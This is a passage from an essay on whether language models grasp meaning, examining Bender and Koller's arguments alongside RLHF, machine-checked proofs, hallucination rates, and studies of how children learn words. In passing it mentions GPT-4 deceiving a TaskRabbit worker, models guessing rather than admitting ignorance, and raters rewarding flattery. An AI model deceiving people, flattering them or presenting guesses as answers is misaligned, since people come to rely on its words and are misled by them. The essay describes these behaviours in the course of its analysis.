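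GPT-3 had only that training, and OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, May 2020) had already reported its results on arithmetic. With worked examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right, about 80 percent of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 can't have been copying most of its answers. But its accuracy fell as the numbers grew, which suggests it hadn't learned a method that works for numbers of any length.

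Today's chatbots do the sum without trouble and give sensible advice about the bear. The sum is a more important test of Bender and Koller's argument than the advice, because a pure language model did it, which they thought none could. Today's chatbots have also learned from ratings, running programs and photographs, none of which the octopus had, so their advice proves less about the argument.

### What the raters add

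Developers usually begin post-training with examples of good replies, which the model learns to predict just as it predicted other text. Many then turn to human ratings. The model produces two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a score r that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

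If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The training program then adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original probabilities.

Suppose a user types "Can you shorten this email?" "Yes, I can" is a plausible continuation, but raters will prefer a shorter email. From many such comparisons, the model can learn what people usually mean by a sentence that could mean several things. The comparisons are therefore evidence about communicative intent. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between form and communicative intent, and they said the training data lack the intent. Their premise that the model is trained only on form is false of a chatbot with this further training.

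The evidence is weak, however. Each comparison records only which of two texts a rater preferred, and it connects the request to another text, not to a thing in the world such as a window or a bear. Raters can also be satisfied for bad reasons. On the island, for example, A might have rated "Cool idea, great job!" highly.

Training on human ratings also makes it harder to defend the stochastic parrots paper's claim that a language model's text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), an artist who has gone through that passage line by line, agrees that a chatbot intends nothing but finds this claim the hardest to accept, because a whole industry calibrates the text to an imagined reader. Salvaggio thinks the industry, not the model, imagines that reader. That may be right, but if training rewards a network for pleasing readers, information about them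 would help it do so. Researchers would need to probe the network's internal activations to find out whether it represents readers.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace the rater with a program. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and the program checks each one, for instance by running the code or comparing the answer with the right one. In a simple version of the method, the parameters (θ) change according to

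Δθ ∝ Σₖ (Rₖ − R̄) × ∇ ln P(attempt k)

where Rₖ is the score of attempt k, R̄ is the average score, and ∇ ln P is the direction that makes the attempt more probable. Suppose two attempts out of eight pass and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so the passing attempts get a weight of +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. The model becomes more likely to do what worked, even if no person has ever written anything like it.

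Further training changes the argument most for Java, because a model that writes programs, runs them and learns from the results has the information that Bender and Koller's imagined model lacked. The gain for English is smaller because a program can check a sum but can't check whether a letter of condolence is kind.

*"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con*, complains that the book considers only text prediction and ignores the abilities that come from reinforcement learning. The complaint has some force against the word "extruding", which suggests that everything in the product was in the raw material. Bender and Hanna could reply that reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes now and then, so its abilities still come from text. But repeated selection can produce something very different from what it started with, as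 when breeders got from wolves to dachshunds over many generations by choosing only among the dogs they had.

Training on checkable tasks also matters to the claim that the machine has no aims, because it rewards outputs for what they achieve, whereas text prediction rewards a model for matching what people wrote. Selection for an effect isn't enough to give something an aim, though. Natural selection produced both thorns that keep animals away and cats that hunt, but only the cat has an aim, because it tries another way when the first one fails.

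### Pictures

Bender and Koller's second example was a model trained on text and photographs with nothing to connect them. Developers now connect the two by training models on photographs with captions. One method rewards the model for matching each caption to its own picture in a large batch, and another trains it to predict the caption's tokens from the picture. Such a model links the word "dog" to something that isn't language.

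Bender and Koller always allowed that training on images as well as text might help a model learn meaning. In her retrospective of May 2026, Bender goes a little further and accepts that models trained on both may meet her definition of understanding, but only in an "extremely thin" way. "Thin" is a fair description because such a model connects the word "dog" with patterns of pixels but has never interacted with a dog.

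Still, "thin" is a matter of degree, and the 2020 argument was about whether models had any access to meaning at all. A four-year-old who knows giraffes only from picture books also has a fairly thin understanding of "giraffe", though she knows a great deal about animals in general. Once Bender grants that pictures provide some understanding, she needs to say how much is enough and why. Because many current chatbots learn from images, her concession also means that critics who call them "synthetic text extruding machines" have to rely more on the claim that nobody intends the text.

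### Timetables and flocks

A chatbot with access to a live timetable can check whether a train has left. Salvaggio thinks this may be useful but changes little about meaning, because the timetable reaches the model as more text. A traveler who checks her phone also gets only text about the train, though she already knows what trains are. Still, the timetable makes the chatbot's answer depend on that particular train, so the answer changes if the train is late. This connects a sentence to the world on one occasion without changing the model's parameters, so the model learns nothing from it. If developers train the model on tasks that require such tools, the results also affect its parameters.

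An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools. It gets a task, takes a step, receives the result and continues, sometimes for hours. If a coding agent's first fix fails the tests, it tries another. When a cat keeps trying to get at a mouse, people ordinarily take its persistence as a sign that it wants the mouse, and on Dennett's view an agent's persistence would also be good evidence of a goal. The goal usually comes from the user, but employees also get many of their goals from others. An agent can therefore be directed at a result in a way that a plain text predictor needn't be. Communicative intent requires more, because the agent would have to aim to change what a reader thinks or does. Most coding doesn't require such an aim, though GPT-4's excuse to the TaskRabbit worker came close to showing one.

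Some critics have looked for a new image for agents. Salvaggio had called them "stochastic flocks", since they often consist of several copies of a model directing and checking one another. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, he explains why he has stepped back from describing agents as parrots, though he doesn't disagree with the original paper. At a meeting of people who design agents, he found that many stop listening when they hear "stochastic parrot". In the title of an essay that also gave him pause, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, says that AI is not a stochastic parrot. Bender replied that the hostility to the metaphor has something to do with misogyny, and asked him to consider the privilege of being able to walk away from it.

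Salvaggio mainly argues that serious criticism of language models never depended on their being useless. An agent that writes working code may still make it unclear who is responsible for a failure, and it still uses a lot of resources. This is a good defense of objections about harm and accountability, but not of the claims about meaning and intent, which depend on what the systems are like and could become false as they change.

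### Proofs that a computer has checked

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. They proved that when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, the equations can "blow up", with the speed becoming infinite at some point.

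More results followed on November 20. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three of them in order of how well people have "digested" them. Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with heavy AI assistance, wrote a readable proof of blowup with no outside force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Alpöge and Buckmaster did the same for Navier–Stokes, but their paper still needs rewriting. Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a far-reaching statement about prime numbers. That proof is enormous and exists only in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof against fixed rules.

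All of these proofs have versions in Lean, which makes them unusually good evidence. Readers may imagine a mind behind fluent prose and fill in its gaps, but this ELIZA effect can't explain the result, because Lean rejects a proof with a gap, however convincing it sounds.

The proofs also count against a claim Bender made in a lecture in November 2024. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared using one to asking a Magic 8 Ball. The ball's answers don't depend on the question. If a proof had 1,000 steps, each with two options and only one of them right, someone choosing at random would complete it about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts. Bender may have meant only that the same process produces true and false output without aiming at truth. That is a different claim, and it also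 describes a model poorly if its training rewarded correct answers.

At a public debate in March 2025, Bender raised a better objection: companies hide their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether a good answer reflects understanding or close modelling of that data. Testing a system on an open problem partly solves this, since nobody can have published the answer beforehand. Even so, the dispute over the Navier–Stokes result shows why Bender wants the data to be open. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies this, and outsiders can't check what its model was trained on.

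### Is mathematics a fair test?

Conceptual role theory is most plausible for mathematics, where much of the meaning lies in formal relations and nobody has to see or touch a prime number to know what one is. But a system could prove theorems about primes without knowing what a physical object, such as a coconut, is.

The blowup result illustrates the gap. Scientific American points out that infinite speed is impossible in nature. The proof is therefore about the equations, and it takes knowledge of water to see that they must describe it wrongly at that point. People also had to check that the formal statement in Lean expresses the problem they cared about.

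Bender and Koller can't easily dismiss mathematics as mere form. They chose the prompt "Three plus five equals" because they thought the task required connecting language to a world outside it, that of arithmetic. If arithmetic was outside language when GPT-2 failed the task, it was still outside when later models succeeded. They could answer that a model with access to a proof checker learns from more than form. That would save the 2020 argument, but the argument would no longer cover the models people use.

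De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, question whether OpenAI has solved the problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. In the past, a logical proof was usually intelligible too, because nobody could write an enormously complicated one without grasping why the theorem was true. Now a proof can be logical without being intelligible, and De Toffoli and Duede say an answer without an intelligible proof isn't yet a solution.

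This is a reasonable view of what mathematicians want, but it concerns their understanding, not the machine's. If people can't yet follow the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis proof, it might contain no ideas, or ideas that nobody has extracted. Tao reports that on a very early look it seems to use the full power of modern work in two advanced fields, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Not all AI proofs are hard to read. In Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture*, the mathematician Will Sawin says that one from OpenAI looks very similar to what mathematicians write, apart from some odd organization that an experienced reader would notice.

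The proofs therefore show that these systems can carry long chains of reasoning to new and correct conclusions. They are not a fair test of whether the systems' words connect to things in the world, because such a test would have to involve those things.

### Guesses and borrowed ideas

The same generation of models does some easier things badly. The firm Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions and measures how often they guess instead of declining when they can't answer correctly. It calls this the hallucination rate. In November 2026 the rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October it was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, but 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

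All four produce text one token at a time, so that can't explain the differences. The scoring used in training might. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, guessing pays when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > c / (1 + c)

If errors carry no penalty, a model can only gain by guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 and declining scores zero, guessing helps only when the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right. A model that learns to follow such a rule needs some internal estimate of that likelihood, which a plain text extruder wouldn't have. Argon's low error rate suggests that it has one but doesn't prove it, because a model that declined every question would have an error rate of zero. We'd also need to know how often Argon declines questions it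 could have answered.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own employees' work, and none met its standard for employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

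*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an October summary of the project, suggests that models do so much better on benchmarks because most benchmarks contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for the test. The same explanation fits the contrast with mathematics. Lean can check a model's proofs thousands of times a day, but no program can determine which of ten findings matters. If so, a model's strengths depend heavily on what can be scored in training, and its start as a text predictor explains less than either side tends to assume.

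### What would count as evidence?

In March 2025, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, the lead author of a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender said that the claim that language models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Bubeck answered that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder" and comes in degrees, and that a chatbot is partly parrot and partly spark.

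Neither Bender nor Bubeck thought benchmarks could show understanding. Bender said that a benchmark is only a selection from the whole wide world, and Bubeck said that you have to interact with a system to see how deep it can go. Bubeck also thought language models might make breakthroughs in mathematics, but he expected that people wouldn't accept them until they fully understood them. The breakthroughs came within eighteen months. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis now tests his prediction about acceptance, because a computer has checked it but people are still working out its strategy.

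In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that the evidence already clearly shows that it does. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes three levels: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning olympiad medals, and revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. In February, Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two, which is as much as we ask of any person. There is a good case that the proofs since then reach the third. Chen and colleagues reject the stochastic parrot objection, which they understand as the claim that a model only recombines patterns and so must fail on new problems.

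Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their reason for relying on behavior, which is that we don't look inside other people's heads to verify that they understand. In the comments there, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a big enough lookup table could give all the right outputs even though only the people who filled it in would be intelligent. He also argues that how an output was produced is relevant evidence. For example, a shopper can recognize fruit at a glance, but not after learning that many people have been making convincing fakes.

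Maudlin is right that the origin of an output matters. The lookup table is a weaker objection now than it was in February, because nobody could have put a proof in the table before anyone had found it. The fake fruit is a better comparison, and it gives researchers a reason to examine the models' internal workings. Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks a human can do, but call it an anthropocentric bias when critics mention tasks that need a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) adds that Chen and colleagues slip from general intelligence to "artificial general intelligence", as though the two terms meant the same thing.

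Their comment also gives less support for machine aims than for machine intelligence. They accept that current models don't form independent goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when somebody asked. If they are right, a system can be intelligent without wanting to say anything, so Bender could accept that the models are intelligent and still argue that their text shows no intent.

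In the May 2026 retrospective, she says that "stochastic parrot" is a description and not a hypothesis, so new results can't refute it, and that what looks like novelty is remixing. A description can remain true of a model that performs well, but examining how the model works can still show it to be false. The claim that a model outputs tokens according to probabilities would hold whatever the model could do. The claim that it stitches sequences together haphazardly is also a description, but what researchers have found inside trained networks counts against it.

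"Remixing" has a similar problem. Every proof in Lean combines familiar symbols according to familiar rules, and so does every proof by a person. If the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis proof is a remix in this sense, it's hard to imagine an output that wouldn't be, and the word doesn't distinguish machines from people. A narrower claim is that models only recombine ideas that people have already had. This claim is worth discussing because it could be false, and it has some support. Epoch found such reuse in research tasks. In a September post about forced blowup in the Euler and related equations, Tao (2026) describes Alpöge and Buckmaster's AI-assisted work as pushing further an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. But most mathematicians also build their reputations by pushing an approach to a result that its inventors couldn't reach.

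Bender has sometimes treated the phrase as more than a description. She and Koller predicted that no pure language model could add three and five, and she told her audience in 2024 that correct output is just chance. Both claims were wrong, but they were informative because people could learn from them what to expect. Ray and Guest (2026) offer a more promising defense in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*. They say the issue is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost", rather than whether language models work, and they want critics to use the parrot metaphor with "mechanistic precision". Critics would then have to say where one kind of working fails and another doesn't. "It extrudes text" doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot about a refund and wants to know whether it will guess, because it is equally true of the model that guesses 4 percent of the time and the one that guesses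 59 percent.

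## The claim that models learn "just like children do"

A five-year-old who says "I want juice" means something by it, although she learned the words by hearing other people use them. If language models learn in much the same way, it seems arbitrary to deny that their words mean anything.

*Large Language Models, Parrots, and Children* (Kesting, 2025) traces the comparison between machines and children to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that researchers build a machine like a child's mind and then educate it. He guessed that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The engineer who thought Google's LaMDA was sentient compared it to a child of seven or eight. In 2023, after a group of authors sued Meta for training its LLaMA models on their books, Meta's lawyers wrote that children learn language from everyday speech, bedtime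 stories and songs on the radio, and that LLaMA had learned it from exposure to text.

Bender and Hanna say AI researchers often claim that models learn "just like children do". In a passage of *The AI Con* reproduced in Goodreads' *The AI Con Quotes*, they argue that babies won't learn a language from television or radio alone, even from programs made for them. Babies need joint attention with a caregiver, in which both attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other does. This gives the child many clues to what the caregiver is trying to communicate. The child can guess what a whole utterance is for, and work out from that what the individual words refer to. Bender and Hanna call the experience of engaging with another mind "intersubjectivity", and add that a language model has no subjectivity.

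The claim they reject could mean that models learn by the same process as children, that they learn from the same kind of data, or that they end up with the same knowledge. One of these can be true without the others. Two people may learn French from the same textbook by different methods, and a third who learned it by living in Paris may speak it just as well.

### Live Mandarin and recorded Mandarin

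In 2003, Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu published the best-known experiment on live and recorded speech. Young babies can hear differences between speech sounds from many languages, but between six and twelve months they get much worse at hearing the differences that their own language doesn't use. Kuhl and colleagues brought 16 American nine-month-olds to 12 sessions of 25 minutes each, in which native Mandarin speakers read to and played with them. Another 16 had similar sessions in English.

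The researchers then taught the babies to turn their heads whenever a repeated Mandarin consonant changed to a similar one. Those who had heard Mandarin got about 66 percent right and the others about 57 percent, where guessing would give 50. After only five hours of Mandarin, the first group did about as well as babies growing up in Taiwan. Other babies had the same number of sessions with recordings of the same speakers, either on video or as sound alone, and did no better than babies who had heard only English.

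This is good evidence that babies of that age learn from people in a way that they don't learn from screens. But the experiment tested whether babies could tell consonants apart, which doesn't require knowing what any Mandarin word means. The recordings also contained everything a learner needed to tell the sounds apart, and speech-recognition programs routinely learn such differences from recordings. The babies must therefore have failed because of how they learn, not because of what the recordings lacked. Bender and Koller's argument is about what a model's training data lack, so the result supports their argument less than their use of it suggests.

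Kuhl has suggested that a live speaker may help by keeping the baby alert, or by supplying information that a recording can't, for instance by looking at the toy she is naming. Language models wouldn't need help staying alert, but they might well need the extra information. A later study by Sarah Roseberry Lytle, Adrian Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl (2018) supports the alertness explanation, at least for consonants. Nine-month-olds started Mandarin videos by touching a screen, and their brain responses showed signs of learning only if they watched with another baby, who couldn't have taught them any Mandarin.

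The evidence about television is uneven. *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (Bender, 2023) cites a 1976 paper by Catherine Snow and colleagues for the claim that exposure to television or radio isn't enough. That paper is about how Dutch mothers of different social classes talk to their children, and it mentions in passing, as Bender and Koller acknowledge, that Dutch children who watch German television don't learn German from it. Stronger evidence comes from a 2010 experiment by Judy DeLoache and colleagues, who used a popular DVD for babies and tested 72 children aged 12 to 18 months. After four weeks, children who had watched the DVD regularly knew no more of its words than children who had never seen it, even if a parent watched with them. Only children whose parents tried to teach them the same words in daily life, without the DVD, did better.

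Older children can learn a lot from media. Vanessa De Wilde, Marc Brysbaert and June Eyckmans tested 780 Dutch-speaking children in Belgium, aged 10 to 12, who had never had English lessons. Many had learned a lot of English anyway, and gaming, social media and speaking had helped most. But these children already had a first language to connect the new words to, and the most useful sources were mainly interactive. The case of Jim, a hearing child of deaf parents, is a closer test of first-language learning. Jacqueline Sachs and colleagues described him in 1981. He had learned most of his English from television. At almost four he could talk, but he put words together in odd ways. He improved quickly once adults started having regular conversations with him.

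### Where the speaker is looking

Dare Baldwin's experiments in the 1990s bear more directly on meaning because they tested how toddlers work out what a word refers to. In one, a toddler played with a new toy while an adult looked at another toy in a bucket and said a made-up name. A learner that linked words to whatever was in view would attach the name to the wrong toy. Toddlers of 18 or 19 months checked where the adult was looking, and later chose the toy from the bucket when they heard the name.

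In another experiment, toddlers heard a new word while examining a new toy. Those aged 18 to 20 months learned the word if the speaker was beside them and looking at the toy, but not if the speaker was out of sight and seemed to be on the telephone, even though they still heard the word while looking at the toy. Toddlers evidently treat a word as a clue to what the speaker has in mind, much as Bender and Hanna say. Bender also cites research in which better joint attention led to faster vocabulary growth. In a small 1986 study, for example, Michael Tomasello and Michael Farrar taught words to ten toddlers, who learned an object's name better if they were already looking at the object.

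A learner could also work out names by counting how often each word and object occur together. It would sometimes attach a name to the wrong toy, but people talk about what is in front of them more often than chance would predict, so the right pairs would stand out over thousands of cases. Babies can learn this way too. In 2008 Linda Smith and Chen Yu showed one-year-olds two objects at a time while playing two made-up words, with no hint of which word went with which object. After a few minutes, the babies looked longer at the correct object when they heard a word. Joint attention makes a learner with limited experience much more efficient, but a learner with far more data may not need it.

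Children may learn from another person because of the person's responses rather than their physical presence. In a study published in 2014, Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff taught made-up verbs to 36 children aged two to two and a half. The children learned the verbs in person and over a video call, but not from a recording of a call with another child, in which the adult's questions and pauses were unrelated to the child watching. However, a 2018 study of 176 toddlers by Georgene Troseth and colleagues found that a responsive speaker on a screen wasn't enough by itself.

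Chatbots respond to people too, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas sees this as a reason to take them seriously. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, he agrees with the critics that much of intelligence is social and depends on dialogue, but he thinks that complex sequence learning and social interaction may together be enough for general intelligence. His argument fits a chatbot in use better than it fits the chatbot's training. A toddler learns from a conversation as it happens, whereas a chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed while it talks. Post-training on ratings is closer to learning from other people, though a model gets much less information from a rating than a child gets from a parent who looks at a dog and says "dog".

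### Children whom adults rarely address

Bender and Hanna overstate the evidence when they write that joint attention with a caregiver is "required". In a 2001 study, Nameera Akhtar, Jennifer Jipson and Maureen Callanan had one adult teach another the name of a new object while a two-year-old looked on. They report that the onlookers learned the name as well as children whom the adult had addressed directly.

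In some communities, most of the speech young children hear is addressed to other people. Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson made daylong recordings of ten children, none older than three, in a Tseltal Maya village in southern Mexico. People spoke directly to the children for less than four minutes an hour on average. Yet judging by rough milestones, the children seemed to babble, say their first words and begin combining words at about the usual ages. Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues estimated that among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in Bolivia, people speak directly to children under four for less than one minute an hour.

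Speaking directly to children still seems to help. Laura Shneidman and Susan Goldin-Meadow studied children in a Yucatec Maya village in Mexico and found that what adults said to them at age two predicted their vocabulary about a year later, but what they overheard did not.

In 1962 Eric Lenneberg described the more unusual case of a boy who had never been able to speak but understood English, so a child can learn to understand a language without speaking it. In a 2023 review, Mikhail Kissine and colleagues discuss autistic children who seem to have learned language, sometimes a foreign one, largely from videos and other media, with little joint attention. Joint attention may therefore be unnecessary for at least some children.

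But none of these children learned from text alone. A child who overhears her aunts cooking can see the pot, smell what is in it and notice who gets up when somebody asks for salt. Even a video shows a dog while somebody says "dog". The studies weaken the claim that children need joint attention to learn words, but not the more modest claim that they learn words while perceiving the people and things the words refer to.

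### Two minutes of nonsense

Babies are good at statistics, though critics often contrast statistical learning with what children do. Kesting quotes the linguist Albert Costa, who wrote that babies in one study had acted as "statistical machines". In the classic experiment of this type, from 1996, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played two minutes of flat, computerized speech to eight-month-olds. It repeated four made-up words, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", in random order with no pauses, so nothing in the sound showed where a word ended.

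The only clue was how well each syllable predicted the next:

P(next syllable | this syllable) = how often the pair occurs / how often this syllable occurs

"Da" always followed "bi", so its probability was 1. Any of the other three words could follow "ku", so the probability of "pa" was only 1/3. In the test, the babies listened longer to sequences that crossed a boundary between words than to the words themselves, which means they could tell the difference. They had done roughly what an n-gram model does, with no caregiver and nothing to look at.

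Children and models may therefore share part of their learning process, but they differ in much else. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2022 that word frequency affects the order of word learning far more in language models than in children. A word's concreteness also mattered quite differently for children, as one would expect if they learn partly by seeing and handling things.

Children also choose much of what they learn from. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the researcher Schulz explains that babies decide what to look at, for how long, and when to look away. As soon as they can act on the world, they set their own problems. Nobody tells a toddler to put clothespins on a cat, she says, or to put Play-Doh under the couch to catch a velociraptor. A model in its first round of training gets text in whatever order the training program supplies. A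 coding agent that keeps trying new fixes is a little more like the toddler, although somebody else picked its problem.

Kesting calls comparisons between children and models "false but discursively powerful". "False" is fair if the comparison is meant to cover the whole learning process, but it is too strong if it means that children don't learn from statistics.

### A hundred million words

Children and language models learn from very different amounts of language. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition to train language models on about as much language as a child receives, estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13. The table compares this with the training data of three models, counting an English token as three-quarters of a word.

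| Learner | Language received | Time a child would need to hear as much |
|---|---|---|
| Child up to 13 | up to 100 million words | 13 years |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion tokens | about 29,000 years |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | about 15 trillion tokens | about 1.5 million years |
| Qwen3 (2025) | about 36 trillion tokens | about 3.5 million years |

The difference shrinks if we count everything a child perceives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a child's optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, which makes about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train the largest models. Most of this is repetitive, since a kitchen looks much the same from one second to the next. But children still learn from a lot of data, even though little of it is language, and it is very different in kind from a model's.

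The BabyLM challenge tests whether a model needs so much text. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million under the stricter limit, from sources such as transcribed speech to children, children's books and subtitles. In the first round, in 2023, a model from the University of Oslo scored higher on the challenge's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by training on easy material before harder material, but this mostly didn't help.

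This result bears on a claim by the linguist Roni Katzir, whom Kesting also quotes, that language models trained on as much text as children receive, or much more, fail to learn fundamental and systematic aspects of language. The claim is no longer true of grammar in general, though it may hold for the constructions that interest him.

The 2024 round included tests of what models of this size learn about grammar and about the world. The grammar test uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and checks which one the model assigns a higher probability. Another test uses pairs in which only one sentence makes sense given basic facts about objects, people and space. Guessing would give 50 percent on either test. The winning model with the larger data limit got about 86 percent of the grammar pairs right, but only about 58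 percent of the pairs about the world.

Bender could fairly say she would expect this result, since grammar is a matter of form and the second test is closer to meaning. But models trained on far more text do much better on the second test, so the low score suggests that 100 million words contain too little about the world rather than that text contains nothing about it. A child learns that a ball rolls off a sloping table by watching it happen, but people rarely write such things down.

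Adding images hasn't easily solved the problem. The 2024 round had a track for models trained on both images and text, and no entry in that track beat the organizers' baseline models. In 2025 the organizers added a track in which a model could learn by interacting with another model, and they limited how many times any entry could train on the text. The limit makes the comparison with children fairer, because children don't hear everything said to them repeated ten or a hundred times.

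### One child's head camera

BabyLM's pictures have little to do with what a child sees. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University instead trained a model on video from an actual childhood (The Irish Times, 2024). From six to 25 months, a boy called Sam wore a camera on his head for a few hours at a time. The researchers used 61 hours of this video, covering about one percent of the time he was awake. It gave them 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly by his parents.

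Vong and colleagues trained the model to match each utterance with a frame from the same moment. They then gave it a word such as "ball" and four of Sam's frames, only one of which contained a ball. It picked the right frame about 62 percent of the time, where chance is 25 percent. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, got about 67 percent. A model trained on shuffled utterances, which no longer matched the frames, did hardly better than chance. With photographs of objects that Sam had never seen, the original model was right only about 35 percent of the time, though this was still better than chance.

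The model learned to connect some words with visible things by association alone, without following anyone's gaze or getting responses from anyone. A learner therefore doesn't have to take part in an interaction to make such connections. This counts against Bender and Hanna's account if they mean it to apply to every possible learner.

However, the footage came from a childhood full of interaction. Sam turned his head toward what his parents showed him, and they named what he was looking at, so joint attention had already paired many words with objects before training began. Someone had also transcribed the speech, so the model, unlike Saffran's babies, did not have to find word boundaries in continuous speech. The words it learned are mostly names of visible things. A two-year-old who knows "ball" can also ask for the ball, or pretend that an orange is one.

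The result has not yet led to models that learn everything a child does from a child's experience. Later in 2024, Bria Long and colleagues released a much larger collection, with 493 hours of video from multiple children. Models trained on it improved with more data, but they generally did worse than models trained on material that people had selected, especially at recognizing what was in an image. Children learn to see from this kind of jumbled, repetitive experience, so they must be doing something that these training methods don't.

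### What similarities and differences can prove

In a lecture in February 2026, Bender called comparisons with children misleading, because children learn language in socially rich situations. She is right if the comparison is about data or the whole learning process. But it doesn't follow that a model can't learn what words mean. Babies also remember new words better after a nap, but that doesn't show that a machine has to sleep to learn them. To show that every learner needs interaction, critics have to identify information that only interaction can provide. They try to do this with their argument about form, which child studies can illustrate but not replace.

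Defenders make the opposite mistake when they infer a similar process from a similar result. A schoolgirl and a pocket calculator both get 56 for seven times eight, but she remembers it from a times table and the calculator computes it in binary. Different processes often produce different mistakes. In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another. It decoded 51 percent of the hidden sentences correctly when they were likely, but only 13 percent when they were unlikely. A person working letter by letter might also make more mistakes on unlikely sentences, but hardly that many more. A year later the researchers found that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason step by step, did much better but still had more trouble with unlikely answers.

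Models can still provide some evidence about what children need. Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman argued in 2022 that if a model learns something without an advantage that children have, that advantage can't be necessary for learning it. The winning BabyLM models learned a good deal of English grammar from 100 million words without interacting with anyone, so interaction isn't necessary for learning that much. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked something else that children have, such as a particular kind of memory.

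Linguists disagree about how much such reasoning shows. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) present the dispute as a friendly dialogue between Norm, a formal linguist, and Claudette, who works with language models. Twenty-five commentators later join them. Futrell and Mahowald think much of the resistance rests on the "String Statistics Strawman", the idea that a model can't be linguistically competent because it is a statistical system that learns from strings of words. Saffran's experiment gives them some support, because babies also learn from the statistics of strings and become competent speakers, though they have much else to learn from.

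*Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, an article from the Canadian research institute Amii, argues that models differ from people in how they use language as well as in how they learn it. Careful experiments suggest that models sometimes rely on memorization when they seem to reason. Models also need extensive safeguards against offensive language, partly because they don't learn in the cultural setting in which babies do. A child who repeats a rude word learns at once from her family's reaction that it is offensive. A model gets similar feedback from human raters, but usually only after it has read the word thousands of times.

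### Schoolchildren in court

In practice, the comparison with children has mattered most in copyright law. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco took opposite views of it within two days. Both had to decide whether the American doctrine of fair use allowed companies to train models on books without the authors' permission. Courts deciding fair use consider, among other things, whether the use harms the market for the original works.

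In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors who sued argued that training language models on their books would lead to a flood of competing books. Judge William Alsup answered that they might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well" would have the same effect. Copyright law, he said, isn't meant to prevent this sort of competition. He ruled that the training was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over those copies.

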